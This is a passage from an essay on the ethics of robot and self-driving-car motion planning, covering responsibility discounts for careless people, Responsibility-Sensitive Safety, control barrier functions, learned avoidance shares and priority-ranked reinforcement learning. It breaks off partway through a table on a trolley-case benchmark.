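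The planner's choice would match Kauppinen's view about the students only if *r* exceeded two thirds, assuming that the truck kills anyone it hits. If *r* were 0.8, the planner would save Sven rather than four students but sacrifice him to save six.

The discount doesn't apply to the planner's other principles, so they weaken its effect. In the example with risks of 0.10 and 0.15, turning also leaves the two people's risks closer together. If equality has the same weight as total risk, and both people would be equally badly hurt, the robot would continue only if *r* exceeded 1. The planner doesn't allow that, so the discount would have no effect in this case.

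A mistake in the formula could make the planner favor endangering the careless person instead of just discounting their risk. The preprint of the 2022 paper misprints the cost function, subtracting the total-risk cost from itself instead of subtracting the responsibility cost. The accompanying text makes the intention clear, but it gives the responsibility cost the same weight as total risk without dividing it by the number of people, *n*. Geisslinger's doctoral thesis, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), adds the division. Without it, the choice in the example would reverse at one sixth instead of one third, and the planner would treat danger to the careless person as a benefit once *r* exceeded 1/*n*, which is 0.1 with ten people nearby.

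Geisslinger warns that a car could then deliberately endanger whoever was responsible, which he says would amount to punishment. Dividing by *n* and keeping *r* below 1 are meant to prevent this. These limits match McMahan's distinction rather well because a careless person's injury still counts as bad, so hurting them never lowers the total-risk cost when nobody else benefits.

But the equality principle can still supply such a reason if its weight is too high. For a careless person, the discount lowers the limit on that weight from half the total-risk weight to (1 − *r*)/2 times the total-risk weight. A survey in Geisslinger's thesis found average weights of 53.5% for total risk and 11.7% for equality. With those weights, if the careless person is in the least danger, the problem returns once *r* exceeds about 0.56. This is another reason to drop the equality principle.

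### How the planner assigns responsibility

A road user's *r* can be positive because they broke a traffic rule, brought a heavy or fast vehicle onto the road, or had the better chance to avoid the collision.

To account for rule-breaking, the planner uses reachable sets, which are the areas that road users could physically and legally get to by a given moment. Someone walking at 1.5 metres per second can cover 3 metres in two seconds, so the planner starts with a circle of that radius around them. If they are on the pavement and the crossing light is red, it removes the road from the circle. The pedestrian isn't responsible for a predicted collision on the pavement, but they must have broken a rule to be hit on the road, so *r* rises in that case. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the size of the increase to future research, though Geisslinger suggests that running a red light should count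 for more than failing to signal.

Drivers also get a small *r* that depends on the mass of their vehicle and the risk it brings into traffic, regardless of their behaviour. This resembles McMahan's claim about the careful driver. The planner takes people's options into account because the parties to a crash can have different options. In a rear-end collision, for example, it assigns responsibility to the driver behind.

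These are reasonable approximations on a road, but they omit most of what Kauppinen's conditions require. A reachable set shows that somebody is where the rules forbid them to be, but not whether they knew this, had an alternative or went there voluntarily, so his marathon runners would get the same *r* as his students.

### People with an excuse

Children are the most worrying case. A four-year-old who runs across on a red light has broken the same rule as an adult, but may not understand the danger. Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately leave age out of their planner, so it can't allow for this. Young children probably also break such rules more often than adults, so giving rule-breakers less protection regardless of age would tend to reduce protection for the people with the best excuse. A confused patient who wanders into a robot's path has much the same excuse but is harder to recognise,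 since confusion may not show in how someone walks.

Other people know the risk but have no reasonable alternative. Kauppinen says his students would not be liable if they were fleeing a terrorist attack. Geisslinger and colleagues accept that running for one's life differs from carelessness, but reply that a planner can only use the information it can get. In a hospital, a nurse sprinting to a cardiac arrest could look much like somebody fooling around. A person who rushes in to catch a falling robot has chosen to enter a dangerous area, but didn't create the danger and shouldn't lose protection for trying to help.

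Sometimes the cause of a dangerous movement is out of sight. Geisslinger describes a car that reacts properly to a second vehicle, which is out of range of the planner's sensors. The planner detects only the manoeuvre and may assign responsibility to the car's driver. A robot could make the same mistake about a woman who stumbles into its path because somebody behind her pushed her.

Even a fairly accurate system for assessing fault would make many such errors. Suppose 100 people suddenly step in front of robots, of whom 20 are careless and 80 have a good excuse. A system that classifies each group correctly 80% of the time would classify 16 of the careless people and 16 of the others as careless. Half the people who lost protection would therefore have had a good excuse. A designer could reduce the effect of these errors by multiplying *r* by the probability that the person is at fault.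 That probability is one half for the people classified as careless here, so an *r* of 0.6 becomes 0.3, which is too small to reverse the choice between 0.10 and 0.15.

Kauppinen himself thinks that judging responsibility takes a kind of mind-reading that self-driving cars won't be capable of soon. He suggests that human drivers might take over where collisions with people are likely, even if that causes more accidents overall. He seems to overrate human drivers. In his first case, the driver recognises the situation from the men's appearance and the time of year, then makes a moral judgement before the truck reaches them. Most real drivers would probably just brake or swerve. Handing control to a human would help even less with a humanoid that is already falling.

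*Automated Driving Without Ethics* (2023) proposes a simpler way to protect people like Sven. The car keeps following the traffic code even when it can't avoid putting someone at risk, and it avoids endangering pedestrians who aren't involved in what is happening on the road. This rule doesn't require judging anyone's motives, but it also protects the pedestrian beside the lost marathon runners, so three blameless people die instead of one.

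### Punishment and deterrence

Discounting harm to people who created the danger could reduce someone's protection because they crossed on a red light, an offence for which a court might impose a small fine. They would get no chance to explain. Geisslinger expects that people may see the discount as punishment, and suggests describing it instead as a responsibility to avoid the collision.

Calling the discount something other than punishment does little to answer the objection, but McMahan's distinction between liability and desert answers part of it. A robot that falls on the joker to spare a bystander isn't punishing the joker, since it would fall on empty floor if it could. This answer assumes that desert is irrelevant, and Gardner and Tanguay-Renaud (2011) argue in *Desert and Avoidability in Self-Defense* that McMahan's reasons for rejecting its relevance to self-defence are not decisive.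 Whether or not desert matters, the lack of a hearing is still a problem, and a broken skull can't be reversed the way a mistaken fine can. This is a good reason to apply a discount only when the evidence of fault is very strong.

Geisslinger and colleagues also defend the discount as a deterrent. If people know that self-driving cars will always stop, some may step in front of them on purpose, and giving those people less protection might discourage this. Teenagers may well step in front of robots in shopping centres in the same way.

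The discount would probably do little to deter people from creating danger. In the usual prank, the robot can stop without endangering anyone else, and it should do so however irresponsible the teenager is. The discount is meant to apply only when protecting the teenager would shift the danger to another person, which is probably rare. To be deterred, the teenager would also have to know about the discount and think about it beforehand. Young children and confused patients won't do either, so the discount would reduce their protection without changing their behavior.

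As designed, however, the planner would apply the discount even when nobody else is in danger. It normally weighs risk against delay, so giving less weight to a careless pedestrian's risk makes the car less likely to slow down for them. This might deter some pranks, but Kauppinen's argument concerns risk that somebody has to bear, so it doesn't support this use of the discount. Geisslinger likewise says that responsibility should matter when risk has to be traded off between people. A better design would count everyone's full risk when weighing risk against delay, and apply the discount only when comparing one person's risk with another's.

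### The missing test

Little evidence supports any of this, because Geisslinger and colleagues left the responsibility term out of their 2,000 simulated scenarios. Geisslinger explains that the other road users never reacted to the car, so the car was responsible for avoiding every collision, even when another vehicle slowly drove into it from behind. His survey also left out responsibility, but he sketches a question for a future survey in which people would choose how to divide risk between a car and a pedestrian who has crossed on red.

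No later study seems to have tested the responsibility cost. In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) train their driving agent on recorded American traffic with the planner's total-risk, equality and maximin costs, but without the responsibility cost. Their reward penalizes hitting a pedestrian or cyclist (15) more than hitting a vehicle (10), regardless of who caused the danger.

A useful simulation would need people who react to the robot and have different reasons for being in its way, including reasons its sensors can't detect. Researchers could then count how often the discount protected a careful person and how often it endangered somebody with an excuse. Testing deterrence would be harder, since it depends on whether real people know about the rule and change their behaviour.

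### Homes and hospitals

Homes and hospitals have no traffic code, so the planner lacks its main evidence of fault. Without rules, a person's reachable set is everywhere they can physically get to. Every possible collision falls inside that set, so nobody is responsible. This is probably the right default for a living room, where a toddler who crawls under a robot or a grandfather who stops in a doorway hasn't broken any rule.

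A hospital could make its own rules, such as painting a lane on the floor for robots and asking people to keep out, but this would be a poor reason for a robot to give less protection to a patient who steps into the lane. Staff could reasonably be expected to learn the rule. However, it would exist largely to make the robot's work easier, and many of the people crossing the line would be ill, lost or hurrying to help someone. The lane may still be a good reason for the robot to move faster inside it and slower outside it.

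Giving people a higher *r* because of their mass would work even less well for robots than for cars. Someone in a heavy powered wheelchair has more mass, with the chair, than someone on foot, so the planner's formula could make them partly responsible for any collision in a corridor. Under Kauppinen's conditions they are not responsible, because they have no reasonable alternative to the wheelchair. A designer who copies the formula from cars should leave mass out of it.

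For a humanoid robot, the clearest case for giving someone less protection is when that person deliberately shoved it. The robot can detect a shove through its joints and motion sensors and may have seen who did it, but that person might have been pushing it away from a child.

### Owners, patients and visitors

Kauppinen also argues that users of self-driving cars should bear more risk than outsiders. In his example, Jerry's well-maintained car veers off the road through bad luck. It can hit Janey, who is sunbathing in a park, or crash into a ravine with Jerry inside. Jerry isn't to blame, but he chose to use a machine that he knew might endanger others, and Janey did nothing comparable. One objection is that Jerry acted like every other user and was merely unlucky. Kauppinen replies that bad luck can excuse Jerry from blame without making it fair for Janey to suffer for his choice.

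Because Jerry's liability is low, Kauppinen suggests that the car might choose at random, with a four in five chance of endangering Jerry and a one in five chance of endangering Janey. Such a lottery is better than a discount when the two risks are equal. Suppose a home robot must fall towards its owner or a visitor, with a risk of 0.20 either way. Under the total-risk principle, even a tiny discount would send it towards the owner every time. Under the lottery, the owner's risk would be 0.16 and the visitor's 0.04, and the total would stay at 0.20.

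The argument applies fairly well to an adult who buys a robot for convenience and invites a friend round, but not to everyone in the household. The owner's children live with the robot and may benefit from it, but they didn't choose it. A disabled owner may need it to get out of bed, so doing without it would be an unreasonable burden. Kauppinen's conditions depend on choice, so benefiting from the robot isn't enough to meet them. Benefiting may still weaken someone's complaint about small risks, such as a bruise from a robot that lifts them every day.

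Hospital patients usually have even less choice. A patient who signs a consent form for a lifting robot has agreed to the ordinary risks of being lifted, but not that the robot should fall on them rather than on a visitor. They may also have signed because nobody else was available to lift them. Nurses know about the robot, but they might lose their jobs if they refused to work near it. Visitors can perhaps leave more easily than patients or nurses, but it would be unreasonable to give them less protection for that reason, since someone visiting a sick relative is hardly choosing to take a risk.

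People also have to consent in advance. Geisslinger notes that they can't approve each decision of a planner that makes ten a second, but they could agree to its principles beforehand. An owner could do this when setting up a home robot. Kauppinen would let users of self-driving cars choose settings that put themselves at more risk, but not settings that protect their own lives at the expense of others. It seems right to apply the same limit to robots, and to let owners accept extra risk only for themselves, not for their children or guests.

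The managers who bought a hospital robot and the company that sold it most clearly chose it and had the most freedom to refuse it. They are seldom within its reach when it falls, so programming the robot to give their safety less weight would rarely shift the danger to them.

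## Sharing the duty to avoid a collision

Most encounters between a robot and a person end harmlessly because one of them slows down or steps aside. When two people meet in a narrow corridor, each usually gives way a little. A robot needs to estimate how much the other person will do to avoid a collision. If it assumes that anyone nearby might walk straight into it, it can hardly move in a crowd, but if it assumes that everyone will do their part, it may hit somebody who is looking at a phone. The methods for dividing this duty come mostly from research on self-driving cars.

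### Fixed rules for giving way

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) give the example of a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway. It can do nothing to guarantee that the cars around it won't hit it, and it would have to stay parked to avoid all such situations. The paper therefore asks only that the car never cause a crash and that it make up for other people's reasonable mistakes.

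The three worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas. It has five rules: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, treat right of way as something others give you, be careful where you can't see, and avoid a crash whenever you can without causing another.

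For the first rule, the rear car must keep at least this distance from the car in front:

*d* = *v*ᵣρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*ᵣ + *a*ρ)² / 2*b* − *v*_f² / 2*B*

Here *v*ᵣ and *v*_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula allows for the rear car accelerating at *a* until it responds and then braking at *b*, while the front car brakes at *B*. If the gap gets shorter than *d*, the rear car must brake once its response time is up. A driver who fails to respond as the rules require is responsible for any crash that follows.

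The rear car's safe distance depends on *B*, the hardest that the car in front is assumed to brake. Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second, with ρ at half a second, *a* at 2, *b* at 4 and *B* at 8 metres per second squared. The rear car must stay 79 metres back. If the rule assumed that the front car could stop instantly, the distance would be 135 metres, and traffic would barely flow. Now suppose a robot follows a person down a corridor, both at 1 metre per second, with the same ρ, *a* and *b* at 1, and *B* at 4. The robot must stay 1.63 metres back, or 1.75 if the person is assumed to be able to stop dead. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a slow robot following someone can probably allow for the worst case by staying only slightly farther back. Allowing for the worst case is harder when people can approach from every side.

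Under the model, pedestrians have priority on residential streets, so a car must always be able to stop before coming within about 50 centimetres of anyone standing there. At a crossing where the pedestrian has a red light, a car may drive as if they will stay on the pavement. If they step out anyway, the car must stop if it has room, but it isn't responsible for a collision if they stepped out too late for it to stop.

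Who is responsible can depend heavily on the parameters. In one example from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, a pedestrian runs along a residential street at 10 kilometres per hour, and a car shouldn't enter the runner's path within 15 metres. If the car enters further away than that and the runner hits it, the runner is responsible. Their stated parameters seem to give about 5 metres, so the 15 may be a mistake. A runner who was 10 metres away would be responsible if the distance were 5 metres, but not if it were 15.

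*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover to show that the model's rules for cars travelling one behind the other prevent collisions, provided that everyone stays within the assumed limits. According to Fierce Electronics' *New safety standard governs self-driving cars*, the model was also among the research behind IEEE 2846, a standard that lists the minimum assumptions a self-driving car's safety model should make about how other road users may behave. IEEE (2026) reports that an amendment published in May adds scenarios and kinds of road user. The working group's eight voting members are all companies, including Waymo, Nvidia and Zoox.

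That standard applies only to road vehicles, and nobody seems to have published a version of the model for humanoids. Mobileye (2026) announced in January that it would buy Mentee Robotics, which makes a humanoid, and named Responsibility-Sensitive Safety among the tools for making humanoids safe. In September, Mobileye still described the model as a foundation for "automotive applications". Adapting it will take some work, because its usual response to danger is to brake, which can make a humanoid fall.

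### A limit on how fast the gap may close

Fixed rules work best where there are lanes and traffic lights. A control barrier function, which is a formula that limits how fast a system may approach an unsafe state, is more general. Engineers often use one as the safety condition in a safety filter.

The designer first chooses a quantity *h* that is positive when things are safe and zero at the edge of danger. For a robot near a person, *h* can be the spare distance, meaning the distance between them beyond some minimum gap. The condition is then

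rate of change of *h* ≥ −α*h*

where α is a number that the designer picks. With 1 metre of spare distance and α at 1 per second, the robot and the person may approach each other at no more than 1 metre per second. With half a metre left, the limit is half a metre per second, and at zero they may not get any closer. If a proposed movement would break this limit, the filter substitutes the nearest one that doesn't.

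Maithani, Arab and colleagues (2025) tested such a filter on a real robot arm in *Proactive Hierarchical Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Prioritization in Close Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, using a camera to track a person's head and hand. They point out that the arm can reach positions where every possible command breaks at least one condition, so their filter may relax the hand's condition, with a penalty, but never the head's. In the trials, the arm moved away whenever the head came close, but a hand that approached slowly could end up touching it. Few people would object to this priority, since both body parts belong to the same person. But the same formula would work just as well for ranking one person's head above another's.

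The condition limits the closing speed, which depends on both the robot and the person, but the robot controls only its own movement. The cautious solution is to meet the condition whatever the person does. If the person might walk towards the robot at 1.5 metres per second, a robot with 1 metre of spare distance must be backing away at 0.5 metres per second, and it can't move towards anyone until the spare distance exceeds 1.5 metres. A robot surrounded by people would have no permitted movement.

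### Dividing the margin

Cosner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving*, replace this worst case with a division of labour. They call the shares "responsibility", though they mean only the avoidance duty. With two parties, each must contribute half of the safety margin that the condition requires, plus or minus an allocation γ. A positive γ means that this party must do more than half, and a negative γ means less. For a robot and a person who control their walking speeds directly, the rule for each is

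own approach speed ≤ ½α*h* − γ

The allocations must add up to at least zero, so one party can do less only if the other does at least that much more.

In the example with 1 metre of spare distance and a combined approach speed limit of 1 metre per second, equal shares allow the robot and the person to approach at 0.5 metres per second each. If the robot's γ is +0.3 and the person's is −0.3, the robot may approach at 0.2 and the person at 0.8.

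Cosner and colleagues prove that if the parties start with some spare distance, the allocations sum to at least zero and everyone keeps to their own limit, the spare distance never drops below zero. The result also requires that each party is physically able to keep to its limit. The proof mostly consists of adding up the individual limits. Their sum is α*h* minus the sum of the allocations, which can't be more than the total limit.

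The theorem doesn't protect a person who is unaware of their limit. Suppose somebody who hasn't noticed the robot walks towards it at 0.8 metres per second, while the robot assumes equal shares and approaches at 0.5. The gap closes at 1.3 metres per second, above the limit of 1. The robot slows as the gap shrinks, but the person doesn't, and the spare distance is gone in about a second.

Giving the robot a fixed γ of 0.3 delays this by less than half a second. The person's speed limit drops along with the spare distance, and at half a metre they should have slowed to 0.55 metres per second. If they never slow down, the robot's γ has to rise from 0.3 at 1 metre to 0.55 at half a metre and 0.8 at zero, when the robot is backing away as fast as the person is walking. A robot can do this if it measures the person's speed and makes up for whatever slowing they fail to do.

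Backing away from one person can endanger another. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues avoided a rule that would make a car speed up when another approaches fast from behind, because speeding up could conflict with the duty to brake for the car in front. Similarly, a robot that backs away from a distracted adult may have a child behind it. The robot then has to choose between two people, as well as decide how much of the effort to avoid a collision it should take on.

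### Learning the shares from recorded behaviour

Shares of the duty can vary with the situation. A driver usually does more to avoid the car ahead than the car behind. Cosner and colleagues trained a neural network to learn such patterns from recordings of traffic in Boston's Seaport district. The network takes a map image and the positions and speeds of two vehicles, and outputs each vehicle's γ. It was trained to produce allocations that every recorded driver appears to have respected.

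Many different allocations fit the same recording. A driver who slows near a junction may be giving way, because of a safety constraint, or looking for a parking space, because of a preference, and the recorded speeds can be identical. Cosner and colleagues therefore favour the largest allocations that fit the recordings. In effect, they assume that drivers were no more careful than they had to be, so the learned share for a given situation should be close to the smallest effort that drivers in the data made there.

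They tested the result in 120 simulated driving scenarios of 10 seconds each. They made a human-like simulated driver reckless by adding 1 metre per second squared to its acceleration, then let one of three filters correct it:

| Filter | Safety violations | Time off the road | Distance score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assume the worst | 0.833% | 1.48% | 290 |
| Equal shares | 2.50% | 0.59% | 309 |
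| Learned shares | 0.833% | 0.54% | 308 |

If the percentages count scenarios, 0.833% is one violation out of 120 and 2.50% is three. That difference could easily be luck, so it is weak evidence that the learned shares combine the strengths of both alternatives. The results better support the complaint about worst-case assumptions, since the filter that makes them covered less distance and spent nearly three times as long off the road as the learned one. The team also excluded pedestrians and assumed that every road user in the scene was a vehicle.

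*Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions* (Remy, Fridovich-Keil and Leung, 2024) instead defines each party's share as its willingness to depart from its desired movement for the sake of safety. A larger γ means less responsibility, the opposite of Cosner's convention, and the values sum to 1. Given everyone's desired movements, a joint safety filter finds the safe combination of movements with the smallest total of γ × (departure)² over all parties.

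Suppose a robot and a person both want to approach each other at 0.8 metres per second, but their combined speed is limited to 1, so they must give up 0.6 between them. If the robot's γ is 0.25 and the person's is 0.75, the robot gives up 0.45 and the person 0.15. The full formula also has two small correction terms. To learn γ, the computer guesses a value, solves this problem for each recorded moment and compares the answer with what people did. The method is differentiable, meaning the computer can calculate how a small change in γ would alter the error, and so adjust γ step by step.

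The method recovered the correct shares from artificial data in which they were known. With real people, it needs to know what they wanted to do, which nobody recorded, so Remy and colleagues wrote a formula for it by hand. They studied pairs of people in a driving simulator who had to swap lanes within a short distance, and assumed that the driver ahead wanted to speed up and the driver behind wanted to hold their speed. The formula therefore assumes an answer to the question of preference or constraint, and a different formula could have produced different shares.

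When a faster car overtook a slower one, the slower driver usually gave way, so the model assigned the faster car less responsibility. When the cars started level at the same speed, which driver gave way varied from pair to pair. The model couldn't represent this variation and assigned both cars equal responsibility in every position.

A newer version, described in *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions* (Remy, Chang and Leung, 2026), addresses that weakness by training a network to give a probability for each possible division of the duty. In an artificial corridor where either of two parties was equally likely to take most of the duty, the network recovered both patterns. This would suit a robot that meets a stranger in a corridor, since it often can't tell in advance who will step aside.

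They also used five minutes of drone recordings of traffic at a real junction, which gave about 30,000 data points. The true shares of responsibility there are unknown, so they tested how well the learned shares predicted the cars' movements over the next second. They counted a prediction as a miss if it was ever wrong by more than a metre. Predicting that everyone would simply do what the model assumed they wanted gave a miss rate of 49.3%. Five versions of the responsibility model had miss rates between 8.7% and 10.1%. A network that predicted movements directly, without modelling responsibility, had a miss rate of 1.27%.

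The shares therefore contain some information about behaviour, but good predictions are weak evidence that they are the right shares. Most cars at the junction were travelling at a steady speed. Two of the five versions learned to give everybody the same share in every scene, and they had the lowest average errors, at 0.178 and 0.185 metres. The model takes about 0.46 seconds to produce an answer, slightly longer than the warning SafeFall gives before a robot lands, so it could help a robot pass people in a corridor but not during a fall. Remy and colleagues leave pedestrians to future work.

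### From who gives way to who ought to

All of these methods learn who gives way in practice, and a robot that uses them assumes that those people should give way. In the lane-swapping result, for example, the slower driver gave way to the faster one, so the model assigned the slower driver more of the duty. Few people would defend this as a rule of the road. The slower drivers may have given way because they were afraid of a crash.

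Pedestrians have more reason to fear a humanoid as heavy as an adult. Suppose people slow to 0.2 metres per second or press themselves against the wall whenever a robot comes down a hospital corridor, and the robot walks on at 0.8. With 1 metre of spare distance, training on recordings of these encounters would give the robot a γ of −0.3 in Cosner's scheme and the people +0.3. The robot has then learned that it may keep walking at 0.8 because others will make room. If a child who hasn't noticed the robot walks towards it at 0.8, they close at 1.6 metres per second, well above the limit of 1.

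The error can also reinforce itself. A robot that gives way less frightens people more, so they give way sooner, and the next round of recordings then seems to confirm that the duty is theirs. If the network's input includes walking speed, it may learn that slow walkers, unlike brisk ones, wait for the robot. Many slow walkers are old or ill, so the people least able to jump aside would get the largest share of the duty to avoid a collision.

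This problem affects the two methods differently. Cosner's method uses the smallest effort found in the data, so a few bold people who refuse to give way could keep everyone's duty low. The 2024 method from Remy and colleagues fits typical behaviour, so a frightened majority would set the shares. Both methods are vulnerable if everyone is too afraid to refuse to give way.

Cosner and colleagues also use the learned shares to analyse crashes. In one example, a car turns onto a road in front of another, which keeps accelerating and hits it. They conclude from the numbers that the accelerating driver is "ultimately culpable", though they acknowledge that this is one of many possible interpretations. The gap between what drivers usually do and what they ought to do seems widest here. By these numbers, the driver did less to avoid a collision than drivers in Boston usually do, which is relevant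 to blame but doesn't establish it. Legal fault and responsibility for creating the danger also depend on other things.

### What could be done about it

Defenders of the learned shares can reply that duties depend partly on common practice. Keeping left on a staircase is only a convention, but once everyone does it, walking on the right is inconsiderate. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) similarly reads Responsibility-Sensitive Safety as forbidding aggressive driving but permitting assertive driving, with the line between them depending on what a particular society accepts. A robot that ignored local custom would also be dangerous because people would find it hard to predict.

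This defence works well for customs that people accept, but poorly for habits they adopt out of fear. The two are hard to tell apart in recordings of movement. Researchers could ask people whether they thought the robot should have given way, or record how people treat each other in the same corridor and use that as a starting point. The second option is cheaper, but people also make way for other people who intimidate them.

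A more practical solution is for the robot to use learned shares to forecast what somebody will probably do, while its designers decide how much it may rely on them. For example, the designers can set a minimum for the robot's own share that applies regardless of the data. Cosner's theorem allows this because it only requires the allocations to add up to at least zero. Raising the robot's γ therefore can't break the guarantee, as long as the robot can physically do what the higher share requires.

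A floor of zero means the robot always does at least half. In the example with the child, it would approach at 0.5 metres per second instead of 0.8, and the robot and child would still close at 1.3 metres per second. A floor of 0.3 would bring their closing speed down to the limit at that moment, though the robot would have to do more as the gap closed. A sensible design might assume that people haven't noticed the robot until they do something that suggests they have, such as changing course, and only then let its share drop towards half. Someone could still change course for another reason, so even then the floor shouldn't go much lower.

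The shares could also depend on how well each party can move. *Capability-Aware Heterogeneous Control Barrier Functions for Decentralized Multi-Robot Safe Navigation* (2026) points out that equal shares assume everyone can manoeuvre equally well. Its method, designed for groups of robots, calculates how hard each robot can accelerate away from the other and never assigns a robot a share it can't physically deliver. Applied to people, this would rightly expect less from somebody with a walking frame than from a teenager. It would also reduce the share of a humanoid in mid-stride that can't stop quickly. The designer would then have to compensate in advance by having the robot walk more slowly wherever people might step out.

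The simplest option is to give people priority everywhere indoors, as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety does on residential streets. This rule needs no data about who gives way, and anyone can understand it. The robot would sometimes get stuck, and a stationary humanoid in a hospital corridor can block a bed on its way to surgery. But a robot carrying laundry can usually wait, and people nearby shouldn't have to work out whether it will give way.

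## Training a controller to respect an order of priorities

Suppose a company decides that a humanoid robot that must fall on somebody should protect a child before an adult, and both before its own hands. Its engineers still have to build that order into a neural network that learns by trial and error. They can assign a penalty to each harm, cap the expected harm, train the priorities in strict order, or add a separate module that restricts what the network may do. The evidence on all four methods comes from simulated cars and simple simulated worlds, mostly grids in which a robot moves between squares.

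### A price for each harm

With a weighted penalty, the designer assigns points to each kind of harm. These penalties weigh harms to different people against each other and, less obviously, against the robot's task. If hitting the child carries a penalty of 300 points and finishing a delivery earns 50, a well-trained controller will continue the delivery as long as the chance of hitting the child is below one in six.

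In one test in *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), simulated cars received no penalty for hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist, and these collisions didn't end the drive. One baseline controller pursued maximum progress and largely disregarded these road users. Another, whose reward relied on a verbal description of car accidents, hit them about 608 times during training.

Very large penalty weights also cause problems. *LPPG-RL* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that designers who want a firm priority have to try extreme weights and retrain repeatedly, with no guarantee that the higher priority will hold. One likely reason is that a huge penalty for a rare event makes scores vary so much between batches of experience that it obscures everything else the controller should be learning.

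Designers can also use people's judgements to set the controller's reward. Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, did this for a simulated car that can't brake in time and must stay in its lane, swerve left or swerve right. Two raters compared pairs of outcomes, and a model learned to give higher scores to the outcomes they preferred. Those scores made up 70% of the reward. The trained controller chose the action with the fewest pedestrian casualties in only 42.5% of the test scenarios, and in about half of scenarios it sacrificed the car instead. Mbrice and colleagues conclude that it had faithfully learned the raters' preferences.

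That conclusion seems too strong. Swerving left minimised casualties in half of the 200 scenarios, so a controller that always swerved left would have scored about 50%. Accuracy rose substantially when the team removed the human feedback, which suggests that the feedback caused the gap. But a controller can depart from the rule without having learned the raters' preferences.

### A cap on expected harm

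In constrained training, the designer writes down a cost for each harm and a limit on the expected total cost. Training then looks for the highest reward that stays within the limit. A common method maximises

reward − λ(cost − limit)

Here λ is again a weight on harm, but the computer adjusts it, so the designer no longer has to guess its value. The computer raises λ while the controller exceeds the limit on harm and lowers it once the controller is below the limit.

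Li and Okhrin trained their simulated car this way on 1,300 recorded traffic scenarios and tested it on 75 others. Their cost function combines the three principles from Geisslinger and colleagues' planner.

| How the car was trained | Risk to others | Risk to the car |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary reward only | 0.398 | 0.082 |
| Cost subtracted from the reward | 0.158 | 0.045 |
| Cap of 1.0 | 0.099 | 0.031 |
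| Cap of 0.75 | 0.088 | 0.031 |
| Cap of 0.6 | 0.071 | 0.029 |

The ordinary reward already penalised collisions. The risk cost adds information about near misses, which are much more common than collisions, and this probably explains much of the improvement. The advantage of a cap over a simple penalty is less certain, because Li and Okhrin report only one penalty setting and the results vary a lot between scenarios. With the cap of 0.6, the standard deviation of the risk to others was 0.074, which is larger than the average.

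A version that capped only the car's own risk, also at 0.6, lowered the risk for others to 0.099. Most of the benefit at that setting therefore came from more careful driving, and relatively little from taking into account who bore the risk.

A cap on average harm also permits rare but severe harm. A limit of 0.01 serious injuries per hour allows a robot to seriously injure someone once every hundred hours, as long as it is harmless otherwise. If the adult and the child share one cap, all of the permitted harm may fall on the child.

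Giving each person a separate cap fixes this unless the caps conflict. If every direction the robot can fall breaks somebody's cap, no controller is acceptable, and the designer hasn't said which cap the robot should break. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, notes that capping two harms at zero can forbid every action in a dilemma. She suggests setting one cap at zero and the other slightly higher. This creates a crude priority, but the higher cap also applies when there is no conflict, so the robot may neglect the person it covers even when it could easily protect both people.

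### A strict ranking

Designers can also rank the priorities without assigning weights to them. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) defines a strict ranking as one in which even an infinitesimal gain in the first priority outweighs a large gain in the second. If protecting the child comes first, the robot must reduce the child's risk from 1.00% to 0.99% even if this raises the adult's from zero to 90%, which few people who say "children first" intend.

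Adding a tolerance makes the ranking more sensible. Training first finds the best achievable result for the child, then keeps every controller within the tolerance of that result and picks the one that is best for the adult. Choosing the tolerance is a moral decision because it sets how much extra risk to the child is allowed for the adult's sake.

Qiu and colleagues build the ranking into each training step. Training improves a network by nudging its internal numbers, and for each priority the computer can calculate the direction of change that would help most. Call this direction *g*ᵢ for priority *i*, and call the change that training actually makes *d*. The method requires, for every priority on the list,

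*g*ᵢ · *d* ≥ −εᵢ

where εᵢ is a small permitted loss, normally zero. Among the changes that meet this condition, it picks the one closest to what the lowest priority would prefer.

In a network with only two adjustable numbers, the child's protection might improve fastest in the direction (1, 0) and the adult's in the direction (−1, 1). Following the adult's direction would make the child less safe, so the method removes the conflicting part and moves in the direction (0, 1). This improves the adult's protection without changing the child's.

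But the child's protection has stopped improving, even if it was still poor. And if the adult's direction had been (−1, 0), the exact opposite of the child's, the network would not have changed at all. To avoid getting stuck, Qiu and colleagues randomly choose how many priorities to train on at each step, counting from the top. With two priorities, about half the steps train only the child's. They report that this outperformed two earlier ranking methods in a two-dimensional navigation task. The condition is based on the assumption that a small change in the network has a proportionally small effect, so it protects the top priority only if the steps are small and the estimated directions are accurate.

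### A benchmark for rankings

*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of tests that measure how well a trained controller follows a ranking of norms. Each norm has four parts: a label for what matters, such as deaths; a function that measures from 0 to 1 how far the controller's behaviour fits the label; a number called its force; and whether the norm requires or prohibits the behaviour. For a prohibition, the controller's score is 1 minus the function's value. No two norms may have the same force, so sorting them by force gives a strict order, called a morality chain.

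They then combine the chain into one score, a weighted average. The lowest norm has a weight of 1. The weight of each higher norm is

(sum of all lower weights + 1) / β

where β is the smallest difference in a norm's score that the designer cares about. With two norms and β at 0.01, the weights are 200 and 1. Improving the upper norm's score by 0.01 is then worth 2 points before averaging, more than the single point that the lower norm can ever contribute.

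One of their cases offers a robot three choices as a trolley approaches. If it does nothing, five people die. It can pull a switch, and three others die, or push one bystander onto the track, and only the bystander dies. One norm is to minimise deaths, and the other is to avoid harming anyone by direct personal action, meaning the push. The weighting rule gives these scores:

| Action | Fewest deaths | No personal harm | Total if no personal harm ranks first | Total if fewest deaths ranks first |
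| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
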